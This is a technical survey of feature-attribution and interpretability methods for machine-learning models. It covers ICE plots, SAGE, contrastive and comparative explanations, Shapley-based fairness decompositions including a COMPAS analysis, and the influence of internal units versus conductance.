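Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned Friedman's check on a few rows into a method of its own. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve for each row of the data, and the partial dependence curve is the average of them all. They demonstrated it on 1,000 artificial observations from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \geq 0] + \text{noise}$$

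The slope for $X_2$ is $-5$ when $X_3$ is negative and $+5$ otherwise, with about half of the data in each case. A boosted-tree model learned this pattern. Its partial dependence plot for $X_2$ was nearly flat, but the ICE plot showed some lines rising and others falling.

An average curve can hide the same kind of structure in real data. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of a neighbourhood's homes was almost level, with at most a slight decline, but the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the price range. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by number of rooms and found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods of larger homes and fall in those of smaller ones. They also plotted the curves' partial derivatives and the standard deviation of those derivatives at each age. The derivatives were close to zero for every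 neighbourhood below an age of about 60, but some were positive and others negative above it, so a user could see where the average stopped being a fair summary.

*VINE* (2019) groups ICE curves because, with thousands of rows, they overlap too much for anyone to see a pattern. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* gives clinical researchers the usual advice to add ICE plots or draw a separate curve for each value of a second feature, since averaging may mask differences between subgroups. Drawing separate curves works if the researcher already suspects which second feature matters.

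Some recent methods search for the second feature automatically. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average effect of $X_1$ is zero over the whole population, but $3x_1$ among inputs with $X_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ among those with $X_2 = -1$. To find such splits, GRANITE compares two explanations of the same model. One counts only a feature's own effect, and the other also counts all its interactions with other features. For $X_1$, the first gives 0 and the second gives $3x_1x_2$. The algorithm divides the inputs step by step, as a decision tree does, choosing the divisions that bring the two explanations closest together. In this example, they agree exactly after a split on $X_2$.

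GRANITE lets an algorithm propose several of what Leino and colleagues call distributions of interest, where the user had only one. This seems a good use of automation as long as the regions are few and easy to describe, which Herbinger and colleagues treat as an implicit constraint on the method. Without that constraint, a model with many interactions could end up with dozens of tiny regions, each with its own explanation. The approach suits tables better than photographs, because a person can understand a region like "neighbourhoods with large homes" but not one like "photographs whose 4,000th pixel is dark".

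Averages can mask subgroups even in the explanation of a single input. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative, and only $x_3$ and $x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive. For an input with negative $x_6$, changing $x_3$ has no effect, yet its SHAP value is generally not zero. SHAP reveals the features in every possible order, and while $x_6$ is hidden, it averages over inputs with either sign of $x_6$, including those for which $x_3$ matters. The value for $x_3$ therefore grows with the share of inputs that have positive $x_6$. A user would read this value as describing a single input, although it partly reflects how the model treats other inputs.

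R-LOCO trains a new model without a feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. It groups inputs for which the same features matter and reports an average for each group. Because it retrains, the result shows how useful the feature is for the task, which may differ from how much the original network uses it. If two features carry the same information, a new model trained without one can use the other, even if the original relied entirely on the one removed.

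### Removing features and measuring the loss

Methods that remove features can also explain a model's behaviour over a population of inputs. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues describe each of their 26 methods by three independent choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it turns the results into a score for each feature. Occlusion sets patches to zero, examines one prediction, and scores each patch by removing it alone. SHAP averages over possible values of the missing features, examines one prediction, and scores features with Shapley values.

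The second choice includes both single predictions and whole datasets. Let $F(x_S)$ be the model's output when it can use only the features in a set $S$. A method can examine this output directly, or it can compare the output with the correct answer $y$ through a loss $\ell$, a number that is larger for worse predictions. Averaging the loss over all inputs and correct answers gives a behaviour of the model on the dataset:

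$$v(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(F(X_S),\, Y\big)\big]$$

The minus sign gives better predictions higher values. A fourth option compares $F(X_S)$ with the model's own full output instead of the correct answer. This suits a user who wants to know what the network relies on, whereas comparing with the correct answer suits one who wants to know where its accuracy comes from. For example, if a network relies heavily on water to recognise ships, but water misleads it as often as it helps, removing water changes many outputs without making them less accurate overall.

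*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), the best-known method for attributing the reduction in a model's loss over a dataset to individual features. SAGE starts with all features hidden, so that the model always gives its average prediction, then reveals them one by one and records how far the loss falls at each step. A feature's SAGE value is the average fall in loss when it is revealed, taken over all orders, and the values add up to the total reduction in loss.

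Simpler methods consider fewer combinations of features than SAGE does. Dropping one feature at a time makes two identical columns both look useless, because the remaining column supplies the same information. Testing each feature alone underrates features that work only together, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the product $x_1 x_2$. SAGE handles both cases by considering every combination. But in its exact form, it gives two perfectly correlated features equal values even if the model uses only one of them. The practical version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and Covert and colleagues note that this makes the values reflect more closely what the model itself uses.

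SAGE also averages over inputs, since each SAGE value is the mean of the SHAP values from explaining the loss on each input separately. A feature that improves some predictions and worsens others can therefore have a SAGE value near zero. Cancellation in the loss differs from cancellation in the gradient, however, as the product example shows if the correct answer is $x_1x_2$ and the loss is the squared error.

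| Summary for $x_1$ in $f = x_1x_2$ | Class: $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ | All four corners |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Average Integrated Gradients from zero | 1/2 | 0 |
| Partial dependence | flat | flat |
| SAGE | 0 | 1/2 |

Over all four corners, the model without features predicts 0 and has a loss of 1. Either feature alone leaves the loss at 1, and both together reduce it to 0, so each gets $1/2$. Within the class, the correct answer is always 1 and the average prediction is also 1, so there is no loss to reduce and both features get 0. SAGE is therefore good for finding which features a network uses to tell classes apart, but poor for finding which ones it relies on within one class, where the correct answer never varies.

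Instead of using SAGE, many scientists average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over their data and discard the features with low averages. Taking absolute values prevents cancellation between inputs, but Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that this practice can still discard a feature the function depends on. They constructed a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. SHAP combines the first feature of one point with the second feature of another, and most of these combinations fall outside the ring, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values so that all the effects cancelled.

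Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the table independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers unreal combinations. They prove that a feature with a small average on the shuffled table has little effect on the predictions and is safe to drop. Leino and colleagues addressed the same worry about unreal inputs by restricting their measure to the data. Both responses are reasonable. SHAP evaluates the model on unreal combinations, so the average has to account for them, while a gradient involves only the immediate surroundings of each real input. Even a sound guarantee for dropping features does not make a global Shapley score a good way to choose the best small set of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against confusing that separate problem with measuring importance.

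## Comparing outcomes, inputs and groups

Averaging over a class changes which inputs an explanation covers, but not the quantity of interest. Explaining why a network answered "sports car" rather than "convertible", or why a lender approves more people from group A than from group B, requires a different quantity.

### Subtracting the foil's score

If the fact is class $c$ and the foil is class $d$, the comparative quantity is the difference between their scores:

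$$f(x) = S_c(x) - S_d(x)$$

A feature has a positive influence on this quantity if a small increase in the feature raises the score for $c$ relative to the score for $d$, whether each score rises or falls.

Leino and colleagues demonstrated the idea on VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into the 1000 ImageNet classes. They cut the network at a convolutional layer and measured each unit's influence on the output for "sports car". The two most influential units responded to a wheel and to the side of the car. When they instead measured influence on the "sports car" output minus the "convertible" output, the most influential unit responded to the hard top. To see what a unit responded to, they computed each pixel's influence on that unit and scaled the photograph's pixels accordingly.

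The paper also shows several photographs of sports cars, and in most of them the leading unit marked the car's top. This is only an illustration, because the paper gives no count, covers one pair of classes, and leaves readers to judge the pictures by eye. One could measure the unit's effect by switching it off and counting how many sports cars the network then labels "convertible".

A small example shows why the roof comes forward. Suppose a layer has three units, for wheels, a hard roof and an open top, and the two scores are

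$$S_{\text{sports}} = 2\cdot\text{wheels} + 1.5\cdot\text{roof}, \qquad S_{\text{conv}} = 2\cdot\text{wheels} + 1.5\cdot\text{open}$$

| Influence of | on "sports car" | on "convertible" | on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| hard roof | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| open top | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Wheels are the most important feature in the plain explanation of "sports car" but are absent from the comparative one. The open top has no influence on the "sports car" score, so an explanation of that score alone would omit it. In the comparison, however, it counts against "sports car" as strongly as the roof counts in favour.

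Attribution gives a slightly different answer. For a photograph with wheels = 1, roof = 1 and open = 0, the scores are 3.5 and 2. With a baseline of zeros, the roof gets credit for the whole difference of 1.5. The open top gets none, because it is absent from both the photograph and the baseline. A user who considers the absence of an open top part of the answer can use a convertible as the baseline instead (wheels = 1, roof = 0, open = 1). The difference between the scores then rises from −1.5 to 1.5, and the roof and the absence of an open top get 1.5 each.

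### What the older methods could already compute

Leino and colleagues credited none of the earlier methods with a choice of quantity, but several can explain a difference between two scores. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial (S_c - S_d)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial x_i}$$

Subtracting the gradients of the two scores therefore gives the comparative answer. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path and multiplies by a fixed distance, so the same subtraction works there, provided both explanations use the same baseline. It also works for SHAP, because Shapley values are additive. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, use this property to explain a model's error by subtracting the explanation of the prediction from the explanation of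 the true outcome.

The subtraction has to come before any step that discards information. Saliency maps usually show absolute values. If a hard roof has a gradient of 1 for "sports car" and −2 for "convertible", its influence on the difference is 3, but subtracting the absolute values gives −1. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero at the end, so a user should subtract the weighted maps before that step. LIME keeps only a few patches and may keep different ones for each class, so one class's list can't be properly subtracted from the other's. The user can instead run LIME once on the difference.

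### Scores and probabilities ask different questions

A network's softmax probability already contains a comparison. Since $\log P_c = S_c - \log\sum_k e^{S_k}$, the gradient of $\log P_c$ is a sum of comparisons with the other classes, each weighted by the other class's probability. Multiplying it by $P_c$ gives the gradient of $P_c$ itself. With only two classes, $c$ and $d$, one comparison remains, with weight $P_d = 1 - P_c$:

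$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c(1 - P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

With two classes, the gradient of a class's probability is the comparative gradient times a factor that is the same for every feature. If the network in the car example had only the classes "sports car" and "convertible", the probability of "sports car" for the photograph above would be 0.82. The gradient of that probability is 0 for wheels, 0.22 for the roof and −0.22 for the open top. A user who asked only "why sports car?" would therefore get the answer to "why sports car rather than convertible?". Wheels would have come first if the gradient had been taken of the raw score instead.

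*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also concludes that backpropagating from the probability instead of the score gives a weighted comparison with the other classes. The review criticizes the original experiments for judging explanations by their effect on the class probability, which made it fairly obvious that the version computed from the probability would do better.

Leino and colleagues define their comparative quantity on the softmax outputs, as $P_c - P_d$. With two classes this equals $2P_c - 1$, so its gradient is just twice that of $P_c$, and the subtraction changes nothing. With more classes, features that matter only to a third class can get in. Add "taxi" to the example, with a score of 2·wheels + 3·sign, where the sign is the lit one on a taxi's roof. For the same photograph, which shows no sign, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. The sign's influence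 on $P_{\text{sports}} - P_{\text{conv}}$ is

$$-3 \times 0.15 \times (0.69 - 0.15) \approx -0.25$$

or about half the size of the roof's 0.48. Adding a sign would take probability from both cars, and more of it from "sports car", which has more to lose. A user who wants to leave taxis out should subtract the scores, or equivalently use $\log(P_c/P_d)$, in which the shared denominator cancels.

The choice between probabilities and scores also matters when a user averages over many inputs. The factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ is 0.25 when a two-class network is undecided about a photograph, and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. An average based on probabilities therefore mostly reflects borderline photographs, while an average based on scores counts all photographs equally.

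### Grad-CAM with a foil

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, adapted Grad-CAM to comparative questions. They call the results contrastive explanations, though formal work on explanation uses that name for something else. The user picks a foil, which the method treats as the correct label. It computes the training loss for that label and backpropagates the loss to the last convolutional layer. The remaining steps are much like Grad-CAM's, but use the gradients of the loss instead of the gradients of a class score.

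For a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, the map marked the neck, which is long and S-shaped in flamingos. For a bull mastiff rather than a boxer, it marked the snout, and for a convertible compared with a coupé, it marked the roof. When the foil was the network's own answer, "bull mastiff", the map marked a cat in the same photograph that kept the network from being fully confident. The evidence is all pictures, and the paper does not test whether changing the marked region would move the network towards the foil.

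The loss for foil $d$ is $-\log P_d$, and its gradient is

$$\sum_{k \neq d} P_k\left(\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

This formula doesn't single out the fact. If the network is almost certain of its answer $c$, $P_c$ is close to 1 and the sum is nearly the comparative gradient. If the network is undecided, the explanation compares the foil with several classes at once.

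Prabhushankar and colleagues computed the maps for all 999 possible foils to "bull mastiff" and found that most were about the same and marked the dog's face. The formula also accounts for this. The scores for "golf ball" or "minibus" presumably depend little on a dog's face, so subtracting their gradients barely changes the ordinary map for "bull mastiff".

The same paper applied the method to a network that rates image quality between 0 and 1. The network rated a distorted photograph of a lighthouse 0.58, and the user could ask why it did not give 0.75 or 1. The loss is the squared error $(f - q)^2$, where $f$ is the network's rating and $q$ is the foil. Its gradient, $2(f-q)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a factor that is the same for every pixel. For a single rating, changing the foil therefore rescales the map or reverses its sign, but cannot alter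 its pattern. The maps for 0.75 and 1 did differ, and the cliff and parts of the sky appeared only in the map for 1. This is probably because the network rates the image patch by patch, and each patch's rating is a different distance from the foil.

### Keeping only what separates two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked with text classifiers and used the last layer of the network. By that point the network has turned the text into a list of numbers $h$, and each class score is a weighted sum of them, $S_k = w_k \cdot h$. The difference between two scores therefore depends on a single direction:

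$$u = w_c - w_d, \qquad S_c - S_d = u \cdot h$$

Anything in $h$ at right angles to $u$ adds the same amount to both scores. The method removes it by projecting $h$ onto $u$:

$$C(h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

In the car example, $h = (1, 1, 0)$ for wheels, roof and open top, and $u = (0, 1.5, -1.5)$. Projecting $h$ onto $u$ gives $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$. The wheels component is now zero, but the difference between the scores is still 1.5.

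The projection keeps what separates the labels, but it does not show which part of the text put it there. For that, Jacovi and colleagues mask a word, or remove a whole concept such as gender from $h$, and compare the network's preference before and after:

$$\delta = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_d} - \frac{q_c}{q_c + q_d}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities before and after the removal. Each fraction is the probability the network would give to $c$ if $c$ and $d$ were its only classes, so it depends only on the difference between their scores. A user can fix the foil and rank words by $\delta$, or fix the word or concept and rank the foils. Ranking the foils shows which alternatives the network uses this information to distinguish from $c$, which heat maps do not show.

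They tried this on a network that reads a short biography and predicts one of 27 professions, with 87.5% accuracy. Removing gender had by far its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", with a $\delta$ of 0.80. The next largest effect was 0.23, for "professor" over "teacher". In the data, 9% of paralegals were men, against 62% of attorneys. The network seems to use gender mainly to separate professions whose biographies are otherwise similar but which differ in their share of men. Masking only names and pronouns gave a smaller effect for "paralegal" over "attorney", about 0.11, but the effect was again largest with "attorney" as the foil. The two figures measure different removals, since a biography can reveal gender through more than names and pronouns. Removing a concept deletes only information that a weighted sum can detect, and only at the last layer, so a result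 of zero does not prove that the network ignored the concept in earlier layers.

In another experiment, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such networks often answer "follows" just because the sentences share words. Removing this cue gave a $\delta$ of 0.43 for "follows" against "neither" and 0.006 for "follows" against "contradicts". A plain explanation would show that shared words matter for "follows", but not that they matter only when the alternative is "neither".

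Jacovi and colleagues also looked at individual errors on this task and found that the plain explanation usually highlighted the same words as one of the comparative ones, most often the one with the correct label as the foil. This is unsurprising because, under the softmax formula, explaining a label's probability already means comparing it with its strongest rivals, and for an error, the correct label is often the strongest rival.

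### Comparing two real inputs

A rejected applicant, *a*, may ask why a particular other applicant, *b*, got a better score. The lender can answer by using *b* as the baseline for *a* instead of the average applicant. Mase and colleagues describe the general technique, called baseline Shapley. It works like SHAP, except that each step switches one of *b*'s values to *a*'s, and the results add up to the gap between the two scores.

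Suppose a lender scores applicants by income and doubles the score for those who own a home. Applicant *a* has income 3 and owns a home, so the score is 6. Applicant *b* has income 1 and rents, so the score is 1.

| Order of switching | Income | Home |
|---|---|---|
| income first | +2 | +3 |
| home first | +4 | +1 |
| average | 3 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients with *b* as the baseline also gives 3 and 2. Explaining each applicant separately against a typical applicant, who has income 2 and rents, and then subtracting gives 2.5 for income and 2.5 for the home. Both results add up to the gap of 5, but only the direct comparison is limited to *a*, *b* and mixtures of the two. For a weighted sum, the two methods would agree.

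People comparing a pair can use the mixtures to answer questions such as what score *b* would get with *a*'s income (3, in this case). Like the altered applicants behind a partial dependence plot, the mixtures can describe people who could not exist. Mixing two photographs pixel by pixel rarely gives a sensible picture. Prabhushankar and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Yash Goyal and co-workers that changes one image on the basis of a second until the network's answer changes to the foil.

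### Splitting a gap between groups

The term "quantity of interest" comes from Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick introduced in 2016. Datta and Sen later worked on the paper by Leino and colleagues. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, summarise QII as changing feature values and observing the effect on the classification. The quantity of interest can be a statistic of a whole population, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. QII needs no gradient, so it can be applied to the yes-or-no decision itself, whereas distributional influence requires a smooth score.

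QII measures a feature's influence on a gap by replacing that feature's value for every applicant with a random draw from the population and recomputing the gap. For the lender whose model favours group A through postcode, randomising income leaves the 2-point gap in average scores unchanged, so income has no influence on it. Randomising postcode closes the gap, so postcode has an influence of 2.

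Random draws can also create impossible applicants, but Mase and colleagues raise a more serious objection for questions of fairness. If a model never receives a person's race, changing the race in the data doesn't change the model's output, so the method assigns race zero influence. Yet a lender can still discriminate by race through postcodes, a practice known as redlining.

Cohort Shapley never changes anyone's data. It reveals a person's features one at a time, as SHAP does, but after each step it averages the predictions for all real people who match that person on the features revealed so far. In the lender's case, group and postcode carry the same information, so each would get 1 point of the 2-point gap even though the model uses only postcode. That split is useful for learning how informative a feature is about the prediction, but not for learning how the model uses the feature,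 which QII measures.

Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime within two years. Its inputs do not include race, and outsiders have no access to the algorithm, but its predictions for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White one. The share of defendants rated as likely to reoffend was about 25 percentage points higher among Black defendants, and cohort Shapley attributed 17 of those points to race. The gap in recorded reoffending was smaller, about 14 points, with 8 attributed to race. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about the tool's fairness, because a variable missing from the data could change the size or sign of these effects.

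The quantity also decides what counts as a gap in the first place. An investigation by Julia Angwin and co-workers in 2016 called COMPAS biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Its defenders replied that fairness should be judged among people with the same rating. Let $r$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flagged people who do, and $m$ the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then

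$$\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Even if the tool is equally reliable for two groups, with $v = 0.6$ and $m = 0.3$ in both, its false alarm rate depends on the share of each group that reoffends. It wrongly flags 47% of non-reoffenders in a group where half reoffend, and 31% in a group where 40% do.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, divide a gap in error rates among the features and add confidence intervals. They trained a classifier on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They measure the share of real high earners whom the classifier identifies, divided by the 50% that guessing would achieve. They first use Shapley values to divide this quantity between men and women, then divide each group's part among the features. With two groups, the first step adds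 little, because the difference between the groups' Shapley values equals the difference between their rates. The gap was 0.482 in favour of men, or 24 percentage points before the division by 50%.

| Contribution to the gap | Shapley value | Equal Surplus value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.218 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |

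A positive number means that a feature widens the gap. Marital status narrows it, because it helps the classifier identify high-earning women more than high-earning men. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work that identified marital status and similar features as the main source of unfairness. The Equal Surplus value credits each feature with its effect alone and divides the remainder equally among the features. It is much faster to compute, and the values still add up to the gap apart from rounding, but the contribution of age nearly doubles. The confidence intervals account for the limited number of people in the data, not for the choice of rule. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues therefore compute five rules and count a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three of them show a significant difference.

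They then applied a standard correction, and the gap fell to 0.047, too small to distinguish from zero. Their figures imply that the classifier found about 84% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women before the correction, and about 69% and 66% after it. Most of the narrowing came from finding fewer high-earning men. Features' contributions to the gap can also cancel, so a classifier with no overall gap may still use one feature that favours men and another that favours women.

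### Whether comparisons help people

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that people want comparative answers. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues ran an online experiment with 628 participants to test whether such answers also help people (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2025). Participants chose exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggested pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed every reason for this suggestion. A comparative one noted that many people would choose resistance training, and explained only that pilates is better for flexibility.

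Buçinca and colleagues predicted the foil with a model of what an average person would choose. Participants who saw these comparisons improved their own skill at the task significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the system's help were no less accurate. A randomly chosen foil led to less learning than a predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Asking participants for their own choice first and using it as the foil gave similar learning and accuracy but left them feeling less competent and less in control.

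The result supports comparison as a way of presenting reasons, and suggests that a system can often guess a useful foil. It is weaker evidence that comparison helps explain neural networks. The suggestions came from a weighted sum that an expert had helped design, so the reasons were known in advance, and a language model put them into words. The experiment measured how well people learned to choose exercises over a short period, not whether they could predict what the system would do. A comparative heat map for a deep network would also have to be correct, and participants could not easily tell if it were wrong.

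## Measuring influence on internal units instead of pixels

Averaging influence over a class works poorly for pixels because the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. An internal unit that detects wheels, however, can have the same effect on the "sports car" score in every photograph. In the $x_1x_2$ example, the influence of $x_1$ averaged to zero over the class with members $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. But if the network computes the product in a unit $z = x_1x_2$ and outputs $z$, that unit has an influence of 1 at both points, so its class average is also 1.

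### Influence at a slice

A slice $s$ splits the network into a part $h$ before the cut and a part $g$ after it, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Leino and colleagues define the influence of unit $j$ at the cut, with activation $z_j$, as the partial derivative of $g$ averaged over inputs drawn from $P$:

$$\chi_j^s(f, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

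The computation is the same as for pixels, except that backpropagation stops at the cut. $P$ is still a distribution over photographs, so a user can measure influence across all ships without knowing what activations ships produce.

In a convolutional layer, each unit sees only one patch of the photograph, so detecting a wheel anywhere in the photograph takes a whole feature map. Leino and colleagues ranked whole maps when they compared sports cars and convertibles. Units in a fully connected layer have no position, so they can be ranked individually.

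Two further axioms extend the measure from inputs to units. One of them, *slice invariance*, applies when a network can be cut in different places with the same unit on the cut. If two slices compute the unit's activation in the same way, and the output depends on that activation in the same way in both, the unit must have the same influence in both.

The *preprocessing* axiom relates the influence of an internal unit to that of an input. Suppose lender A's model receives an applicant's annual and monthly income. Lender B's model receives only the annual income, divides it by 12 in an internal unit, and is otherwise identical to A's. The axiom requires that unit to have the same influence in B's model as the monthly income input has in A's.

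If the influence of an input is its average gradient, only the formula above satisfies both axioms. For any unit, one can build a slice that passes on the whole input unchanged and adds the unit's activation as one more number. In this slice, the activation behaves like an extra input whose value the others determine, so the preprocessing axiom requires its influence to be calculated as an input's would be. By slice invariance, the unit has the same influence in the original slice.

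However, the axioms do not put different units on a common scale. In a network with rectifiers, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged. But it also doubles the unit's activation and halves its influence, which can change how the unit ranks against others.

### Switching off pixels and units

Leino and colleagues tested whether a ranking of features made for a whole class works for its individual photographs. They used VGG16 and five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they compared a ranking by influence made for that photograph alone with one averaged over its class. They set features to zero in the order of each ranking and recorded how quickly the output for the predicted class fell. The features were either pixels, ranked using Integrated Gradients, or the 4,096 units of the first fully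 connected layer, ranked using the slice formula.

For units, the class ranking reduced the output almost as quickly as the photograph's own ranking, but the gap was clearly larger for pixels. A single list of units, unlike a single list of pixels, can therefore describe much of what the network relies on across a class.

Removing units also reduced the output faster than removing the same percentage of pixels. This is weaker evidence for units, because the two curves use different measures, one an attribution and the other an influence, and 1% of the pixels is not equivalent to 1% of the units in a layer close to the output. The gap between individual and class rankings avoids these problems because it compares pixels with pixels and units with units.

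### Recognising a class with a few units

If a few units carry most of the information about a class, the network should still recognise the class when the rest of the layer is off. To test this, Leino and colleagues kept the $\alpha$ units with the largest positive influence on a class's output and the $\beta$ units with the most negative influence. They set all other units in the first fully connected layer to zero and called the resulting network an expert. Its answer is "yes" if the class still gets the highest output and "no" otherwise.

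The table gives the recall for five randomly selected classes, which is the share of a class's photographs that the network recognises.

| Class | Full network | Expert, units chosen by influence | Expert, units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

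Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, was 1.0 in every case. The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer's units, and Leino and colleagues report that as few as 1% of the units, about 41, could match the full network.

They also published results for 156 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on one class, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The full layer scored .685. The 16 units with the largest positive influence scored .759 on their own and the top 32 scored .837, but the top 256 scored only .648. The best score, .944, came from using 512 units with positive influence and 512 with negative influence.

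Fewer units can probably give higher recall because the full network has to rank "chainsaw" above 999 other classes, and switching off most of the layer also removes evidence for those classes. The higher recall may therefore come more from lower scores for other classes than from better detection of chainsaws. The perfect precision suggests that the experts did not simply classify every photograph as positive, but the paper does not report how many photographs of other classes they were tested on.

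The way the experts were selected probably also inflates their recall. Leino and colleagues tried many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and kept the pair with the highest recall. They don't mention testing that pair on separate photographs from those used to choose it, so some of the improvement may come from picking a pair that happened to do well on those photographs.

There is stronger evidence for the advantage of influence over activation, because the activation column also reports the best recall found. Experts built from the most active units needed at least half of the layer to match the full network, and had zero recall with about 1% of it. However, the evidence comes from only five classes and one network, a 2014 design.

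Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a larger test of the idea that each class depends on a few units. They used a VGG-16 network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and studied the 512 units (here, whole feature maps) of its last convolutional layer. They removed one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network became at telling one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by this effect on training photographs and tested the ranking on held-out ones.

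| Units in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% |
| all except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| all except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points. As in the expert experiment, removing the least important units sometimes improved accuracy for a class.

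To find out what the units detect, Bau and colleagues compared the regions where each unit was most active with regions that another model had labelled as snow, trees and so on. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. These results strongly support the claim that the network relies on a few units to recognise a class. Bau and colleagues ranked the units by the effect of removing them, so the results don't show that influence is the best way to find those units.

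### Conductance and the dispute over completeness

A few months after Leino and colleagues released their paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a rival measure called conductance. Integrated Gradients credits the output to pixels, and conductance is the part of that credit that flows through a given unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the formula simplifies to

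$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{d z_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. As the photograph fades in from black, one multiplies the unit's influence at each step by the change in its activation, then adds up the results. The conductances of all units in a layer sum to the output at the photograph minus the output at the baseline, so the measure satisfies completeness.

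Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a network's only hidden unit computes $z = -x$, and the network outputs $z$. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is −1. The unit's influence is +1, but its conductance is −1. They consider the positive value "highly undesirable" because this one unit accounts for the whole negative output. However, +1 correctly describes how the output responds to the unit, since raising the unit's activation would raise the output. The conductance is −1 because the activation fell from 0 to −1.

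Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They removed feature maps one at a time from Inception, an image classifier, and from a network that rates the sentiment of text. They then checked how well several measures predicted the resulting change in score. The table shows average correlations for 100 inputs to each network.

| Measure | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | .07 | .19 |
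| Influence | .49 | −.43 |
| Conductance | .79 | .88 |
| Gradient times activation | .92 | .99 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the high figures for gradient times activation partly to the test itself, because that product approximates the effect of removing a single unit. In the image network, removing an average of 3.7 feature maps with high conductance was enough to change the label. Removing the ten feature maps with the highest influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

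They also tested the measures at the level of classes. They averaged each measure over the training photographs of a label, selected the feature maps with the highest averages, and trained a simple classifier on those maps alone. Over four sets of five labels, five maps chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 69%, against 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for influence and 47% for activation. With 20 maps, the accuracies were 88%, 84%, 73% and 60%, in the same order. Each label had only about 20 test photographs.

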